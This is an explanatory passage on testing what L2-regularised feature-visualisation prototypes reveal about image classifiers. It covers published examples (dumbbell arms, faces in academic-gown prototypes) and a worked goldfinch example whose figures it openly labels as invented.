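Jiang and colleagues defend the L2 penalty because other regularisers distort what each pixel means. At convergence, each pixel of an L2 prototype is a multiple of the score's derivative with respect to that pixel. The penalty contains no patterns learned from photographs, so it cannot fill in the missing parts of a bird. Anything resembling a beak therefore came through the classifier's gradient, unless it was left over from the starting image or the viewer imagined it.

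This makes L2 prototypes useful for finding things to test, especially objects that should not be in the prototype. *Inceptionism*, a 2015 post on Google's research blog by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, gives the best-known example. Its optimised images of dumbbells included muscular arms, and the post suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

Google made the images with a constraint that neighbouring pixels should be correlated, not with an L2 penalty alone. Like the L2 penalty, this constraint contains no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the network. The images do not show how much arms matter when the network classifies photographs. Measuring that would require comparing its accuracy on photographs of dumbbells with and without people.

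Tagade and Rumbelow ran a test of this kind. Their ResNet-18 prototype for "academic gown" contained a prominent face, while the one for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, had only a faint one. They predicted that the network would mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was present. In photographs of mortarboards without gowns, it recognised the cap in 92.3% of those without a face and 70.5% of those with one. The average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 without a face to 0.25 with one. Photographs with faces may differ in other ways, such as the size of the cap, but the result fits the prediction well.

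A second prediction from the same prototypes has weaker support. The face in the gown prototype was light-skinned, which suggested that the network would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people. It recognised them on 72.5% of lighter-skinned people and 60% of darker-skinned people. With about 50 photographs in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, so the 12.5-point gap could easily be chance. Confirming the bias would require a larger sample.

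Objects in the background are weaker evidence about the classifier when the method uses photographs of the class. Görgün and colleagues found that the hidden channels most relevant to "pineapple" produced pictures of groups of fruit, and they interpreted this as a sign of overfitting. Many training photographs of pineapples show several fruits, so the groups could come partly from the photographs that their method, VITAL, matches, although it is designed to leave out irrelevant features.

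### A worked example

Suppose a user makes an L2 prototype for the class "goldfinch" from a ResNet-50. It is mostly grey, with five patches where black meets yellow and several thin, dark diagonal lines. The user has run the controls for the settings, and the search has converged. The black and yellow patches appear in all ten runs from random starts, though in different positions, and the lines appear in six. The numbers in this example are invented.

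In these optimised images, the goldfinch score is highly sensitive to black and yellow boundaries. The patches look like the bird's wing bars and the lines like twigs, but these are guesses. The grey background isn't reliable evidence of whether foliage affects the score, and the separate patches don't show whether a high score requires a whole bird.

The user first adds one of the patches to 200 photographs of other subjects and measures the margin, which is the goldfinch score minus the highest score of any other class.

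| Addition to the photograph | Average change in margin |
|---|---|
| Patch from the goldfinch prototype | +3.0 |
| Patch of the same norm from a teapot prototype | +0.2 |
| Cut-out of a real goldfinch wing | +2.6 |
| The same wing with yellow changed to blue | +0.7 |

Unlike an arbitrary strong pattern, the patch raises the margin in photographs. The real wing raises it almost as much, which supports the guess that the patches are wing bars. Changing the yellow to blue removes most of the effect, so the network is not responding to the edge alone.

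Next, the user edits photographs of goldfinches, of which the network originally recognises 90%.

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove the twigs | 89% |
| Retouch an equally large area elsewhere | 89% |
| Replace the background with one from another goldfinch photograph | 88% |
| Replace the background with one from a different class | 70% |
| Draw tile borders but leave the tiles in place | 87% |
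| Draw tile borders and shuffle the tiles | 62% |

Removing the twigs has no more effect than ordinary retouching, so the claim about twigs is unsupported. The lines in the prototype may represent something else or come from the architecture. The background clearly matters, although it was grey in the prototype. The arrangement of parts also matters, although the prototype's patches were scattered.

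The user can now claim that black and yellow wing patterns raise this network's goldfinch score in photographs, that the yellow is important, and that the network's accuracy also depends on the background and on how the parts of the image fit together. The claims about the wing patterns started from something visible in the prototype. Those about the background and the fit of the parts came from testing whether the network ignores both, as the prototype's grey background and scattered patches suggested.
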